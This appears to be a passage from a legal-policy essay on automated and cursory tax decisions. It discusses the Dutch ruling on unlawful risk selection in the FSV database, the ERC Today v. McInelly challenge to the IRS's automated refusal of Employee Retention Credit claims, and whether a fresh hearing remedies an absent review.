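| Declines to decide | United States, *ERC Today v. McInelly* | The firms that sued had not shown that the programme harmed them |

The difference between cancelling an assessment and sending it back often depends on time limits. The Bombay High Court cancelled the KMG Wires assessment but ordered a new one, so the company may end up with the same bill. Nayyar's assessment came at the end of December, just before the deadline, so the tax department had little chance of replacing it once the courts had cancelled it.

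### The Dutch ruling on unlawful selection

In her 2014 tax return, a Dutch woman deducted costs related to alimony and medical care. The Belastingdienst questioned both deductions, refused the first and reduced the second. She lost her appeals, and she didn't complain about how the Belastingdienst had chosen her return until she reached the Supreme Court.

Her complaint concerned project 1043, named after a code that marked a person's tax returns for checking over the next five years. The Belastingdienst recorded people with this code in a fraud database, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). High medical costs were one reason for selection. For a time, nationality was another, according to Perdaems (2021) in *Risicoselectie en verwerking persoonsgegevens*. She could hardly have objected sooner, because journalists first exposed the database in February 2020 and most of the details came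 out after the appeal court ruled that June.

The Supreme Court does not investigate new facts, so on 10 December 2021 it rejected her case. But it added guidance for other taxpayers. Van der Voort Maarschalk (2021) reproduces and criticises this guidance in *Geen correctie van aangifte als controle voortvloeit uit risicoselectie*. Under this guidance, an inspector who finds one unjustified deduction may check the same person's other years, even if the Belastingdienst then stores the finding in an unlawful database. A breach of privacy law does not by itself reduce a correctly calculated bill. The taxpayer can claim compensation for the breach separately, but not from the tax court.

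The exception is for selection that violates a fundamental right, such as freedom from discrimination by origin, sexual orientation or religion. A court may then find the check so improper that the inspector loses the power to correct the return on the points the check uncovered. The Court chose this remedy because excluding the inspector's documents would not have helped a taxpayer who has to prove her own deductions. Perdaems points out that exclusion could still matter where the inspector has the burden of proof.

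The Court's adviser, Advocate General Niessen, had proposed a broader rule, that unlawful selection makes the assessment unlawful too. The Court held only that a judge might bar the correction after discriminatory selection. Van der Voort Maarschalk thinks this was too hesitant and would bar the correction, at least as a starting point. He seems right, because a person's religion is one of the worst reasons to check their medical receipts.

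Lower courts have applied the exception sparingly. A lawyer writing for Nextens describes three appeal rulings from early 2022, all against the taxpayer. In one, the Belastingdienst had given code 1043 to every client of a tax adviser under criminal investigation. The Amsterdam court held that a possible listing in the database was not enough, because it saw no violation of a fundamental right. Another court rejected a claim that mentioned project 1043 without explaining how the project had violated the taxpayer's rights.

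A taxpayer who does give such an explanation is entitled to the data needed to test it, but the Belastingdienst may not have it. PwC found that the agency had not archived its selection rules and could no longer say why its system had selected the returns behind some 102,000 entries in the database. The Supreme Court did not say what should happen when the data is missing, but an inspector who cannot offer a neutral reason for the selection ought to lose on that issue.

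The guidance concerns how the authority picked a return, not how carefully an official then examined it, but it suggests that a rubber stamp alone would not lower a Dutch tax bill. The Dutch regulator considers rubber-stamping a profile unlawful without a specific statute. A taxpayer who proved it had happened could still owe the same amount, because the Court will not reduce a correct bill for an ordinary breach of data protection law. A judge could treat a rubber stamp differently, because Article 22 of the GDPR concerns the decision itself, not the storage of data, and the Court did not discuss that article.

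### When a later hearing is enough

Under EU law, an authority must normally hear people before deciding against them. In Dutch tax practice, this matters mainly for VAT and customs duties. *EU verdedigingsbeginsel na HR 24 juni 2022* (2022) explains that the right has limits. If the authority failed to hear a business, the court considers, separately for each return period, whether the outcome could have been different with a hearing.

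The test is sensible when a business cannot name anything it would have said. It fits a rubber stamp less well, because the taxpayer may have already said everything in a reply that nobody read. A court would then have to ask whether a reviewer who read the reply could have reached a different conclusion. That is possible for the French owner who takes the pool down every September, but not for the owner of a sunken concrete pool, who would get no remedy for being ignored.

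The Dutch Supreme Court has also accepted that when the authority is entitled to collect tax quickly, it may wait until the objection stage to hear the taxpayer. An earlier warning might give the taxpayer time to move the money. But this allows the authority to delay hearings for the people most likely to have to pay before they are heard.

### *ERC Today v. McInelly*

During the pandemic, Congress created the Employee Retention Credit (ERC) to help employers keep their staff. An employer qualified if a government order fully or partly suspended its business, or if its receipts fell far enough. The credit was initially 50% of qualifying wages, up to $5,000 per employee, and later rose to 70%, up to $7,000 per employee per quarter.

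Employers could claim the Employee Retention Credit for past quarters on a paper form, and promoters marketed it aggressively. In September 2023, the IRS stopped processing new claims while it worked out what to do. By the end of the year, more than 1.1 million claims were waiting for further review, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Navigating the IRS's ERC Claim Processing Moratorium and "Risking" Procedures*.

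Tax Controversy 360's *The Employee Retention Credit* recounts that every claim received individual review before the pause. But TIGTA found that hurried checks between January 2022 and June 2023 may have let through hundreds of millions of dollars in mistaken payments. TIGTA's *Management Took Actions to Address Erroneous Employee Retention Credit Claims* (2024) reports that the IRS only partly agreed to review 184,923 returns, citing competing priorities and the time left to act.

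The IRS replaced those checks with a risk model, which it called "risking". The model compared what employers had submitted with public information, such as state closure orders, and predicted whether each claim was valid. Under a programme called Disallowance During Processing, the IRS refused claims that the model rated high-risk without an employee looking at them.

By August 2024 the IRS (2024) had sent 28,000 refusals, which it estimated would prevent up to $5 billion in improper payments. In a typical letter, the IRS told the employer that IRS records showed no relevant government order, or no sufficient fall in receipts. But TIGTA had found that the IRS had no readily available data to check either condition. The letters may therefore have meant little more than that the IRS had found nothing in the employer's favour.

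Two firms that prepared claims, ERC Today and Stenson Tamaddon, sued in Arizona in November 2024. They worked for a share of each refund, so a refusal cost them their fee. In January 2025 they asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. They wanted the IRS to stop the automatic refusals, withdraw those it had already sent and have employees look at each claim again.

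The plaintiffs argued that the IRS had acted arbitrarily, because the model kept the agency from collecting the information it needed to judge a claim. They also argued that the IRS had exceeded its powers by giving employers no chance to be heard, and had violated their constitutional right to due process. In their view, the IRS had turned against a credit that Congress wanted it to pay. The IRS replied that its way of rejecting claims too risky to pay was reasonable, according to Law360's *ERC Today LLC et al v McInelly et al*.

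Judge McNamee refused the injunction on 7 April 2025. To have standing in an American federal court, people who sue must have suffered an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can probably put right. The judge accepted that lost fees were an injury and that the refusals caused it. He was not convinced that an injunction would help, since returning to the old procedure might not produce more approvals, and the old procedure had probably approved too many claims.

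The judge also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review only an agency's final actions. He held that the final action was the refusal of a particular claim, not the method of screening it. He added that employers could challenge the refusal of their own claims, but the firms could not enforce their clients' constitutional rights for them. But he noted that the IRS had conceded that the model might be refusing legitimate claims.

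The law firm Fox Rothschild's alert on the case, *Ruling Allows IRS to Automate Review of Employee Retention Credit Claims*, has a misleading title. In the alert, Renta and Novotny explain that the judge did not decide whether the software was fair or legal.

On appeal, the firms complained that the IRS did not scrutinise "flawed predictions", according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Automated Employee Retention Credit Review Unfair, Firms Say* (2025). The Ninth Circuit upheld the Arizona result on 17 March 2026 in *ERC Today, LLC v. John McInelly* (2026), but for nearly the opposite reason. The three judges thought the firms had not shown an injury. The firms had pointed to a handful of refused claims without showing that their clients' overall refusal rate had risen, that they were earning less, or that disputes after a refusal cost them more than an examination beforehand.

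The firms also complained that their clients now had to prove their claims after a refusal instead of before a decision. The judges answered that those procedures protect employers, not the businesses that prepare their claims, and that the firms had expressly said they were not trying to enforce their clients' rights. The judges did not consider whether the programme was lawful. They sent the case back to Arizona, where the firms may be able to amend their complaint.

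Better figures could solve the problem of injury, and the firms should be able to compile them from their own files. The firms would still face Judge McNamee's other objections, which the appeal left in place.

### Employers who sue for themselves

An employer clearly has standing to sue if the IRS has refused its claim. Tax Controversy 360's *The Employee Retention Credit* (2026) therefore recommends that employers consider challenging the automated process in their own refund suits. Bloomberg Government's *Pandemic Credit Refund Suits Expected to Surge as Deadline Nears* (2026) reported that more of these suits were likely as the deadline for the first letters approached.

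So far, the suits have raised other issues. First Source, which handles payroll for nursing homes and similar businesses, sued in Ohio for a refund of about $20.2 million and, separately, for an order striking down the IRS's guidance on the credit. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Procedural and Jurisdictional Limitations in Challenging IRS Notice 2021-20* reports that the judge dismissed the separate claims in June 2026, partly because the refund suit was an adequate remedy. First Source didn't challenge the risk model, but the same reasoning could block a separate challenge to it.

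A Tennessee restaurant company, JPM, sued because the IRS had not released $338,100. A judge held in July 2025 that the IRS no longer has to examine a claim once the employer has sued and the Department of Justice has taken over the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Can't Process ERC Claims After Companies Sue, Judge Says* (2025). An employer that sues to get an IRS official to examine its claim may therefore lose any right to that examination.

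Cruz (2026) reports in *2 Law Firms Say IRS Wrongly Denied COVID-19 Tax Credits* that two law firms sued in Georgia in August 2026 over COVID-19 tax credits the IRS had denied them. The firms agreed to drop the suits before the end of the month, according to Aaro (2026) in *Law Firms End COVID-19 Tax Credit Suits Against IRS*.

Even a refund suit that reaches judgment may never test the model. The court decides for itself whether the employer was entitled to the credit, so the employer mostly needs to present evidence about its payroll. An employer that proves it was entitled wins without discussing the software, and one that cannot will probably lose even if no official ever saw its claim. The preparers cared about the process but could not sue over it.

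### Is a fresh hearing fair enough?

Tax authorities have a strong argument against cancelling a bill just because the review was poor. If the tax is due, cancelling the bill lets someone keep money they owe, at the expense of everyone who paid. In a fresh hearing, a court or tribunal decides the tax question anew, so the taxpayer gets the independent consideration of the evidence that the reviewer failed to provide.

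Cancellation could be expensive, judging by the ERC figures. The IRS's early indications were that more than 90% of the 28,000 letters were valid, which would mean fewer than 2,800 were wrong. At an average of roughly $179,000 a letter, the wrong refusals would be worth up to $500 million, and paying every refused claim would give about $4.5 billion to claimants who weren't entitled to it. These sums are rough, because the $5 billion total was an upper estimate and the wrong refusals may not have been of average size. The IRS also had an interest in reporting a high share of valid letters, and did not explain what it counted as "validly issued".

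The case for the fresh hearing is weaker for the 2,800 because the hearing helps only those who ask for it, and some of the early letters left out the paragraph explaining how to appeal. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, lists confusing refusal notices among the most serious problems in its *2025 National Taxpayer Advocate Annual Report to Congress* (2026), because they put taxpayers' right to review at risk. It is also hard for an employer to answer a letter that misdescribes its claim, and a former IRS chief of staff, now at a law firm, says in Accounting Today's *ERC claim disputes heading to court* that even audits often end in "pattern" letters that do this.

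Employers also have only two years from the refusal to settle the matter or sue, and an appeal within the IRS does not extend that deadline. After the deadline, the IRS cannot pay, even if it decides that the employer was right (IRS, 2026), so a small business could lose the money by waiting for its internal appeal. In April 2026 the IRS introduced a simpler way to request more time, but only for employers with six months or less remaining, and an extension counts only if both sides sign it before the deadline.

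Testing the two positions requires knowing how many people appeal and how many of them succeed. The IRS statement on the 28,000 letters gives neither number, and a success rate alone would mislead. Suppose 2,800 letters were wrong and 14,000 employers appealed, including everyone who got a wrong letter. If every appeal were decided correctly, only 20% would succeed, yet no mistake would remain. If instead only 400 employers appealed, 300 of them with good claims, the success rate would be 75%. Appeals would look like an effective safeguard, but 2,500 mistakes would remain.

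In the case of the false report about Vasuki, officials took a second look whether or not anyone appealed, and four out of five finished reassessments added no income. Ordinary flags are unlikely to fail at that rate, but most of the flags in a group can evidently be wrong even when each one looks plausible on its own.

A nominal review is easier to remedy when the taxpayer has been told to pay than when they are claiming a refund. The authority can suspend collection until an official has properly considered the case, which costs the public little if the tax turns out to be due. Suspending collection does not help with refunds like the ERC, because the authority already has the money the employer needs.

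The critics' remaining argument is that officials will stop checking if skipping the check has no consequences. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The American penalty rulings made the IRS produce its paperwork, but that tells us more about whether officials signed than whether they considered the case. Indian courts cancel assessments outright, but the approval in Nayyar's case dates from 2018, years before the High Court rulings in *Sapna Gupta* and *Serajuddin*, so it cannot show whether superiors have read more carefully since. An office that risks losing its assessments may hire more reviewers, or it may only improve the wording of its template approvals.

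Sending a case back is often the best compromise. The authority keeps its claim to any tax that is due, but has to do the review it skipped. Even at two hours each, reviewing the 28,000 refusals would take 56,000 hours, or about 33 people working for a year, to find mistakes worth up to $500 million. Spending the same time on all 1.1 million waiting claims would have taken about 1,300 people a year, which explains why the IRS wanted a model, but people could still have checked the claims it marked for refusal.

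When an entire programme has skipped the review, the authority should reopen every affected case itself, because a remedy that depends on lawsuits leaves out everyone who did not sue. The IRS did something similar on a smaller scale in 2024. After learning that some letters lacked the paragraph on appeals, it committed to sending the missing wording to every affected employer, including those who had never complained.
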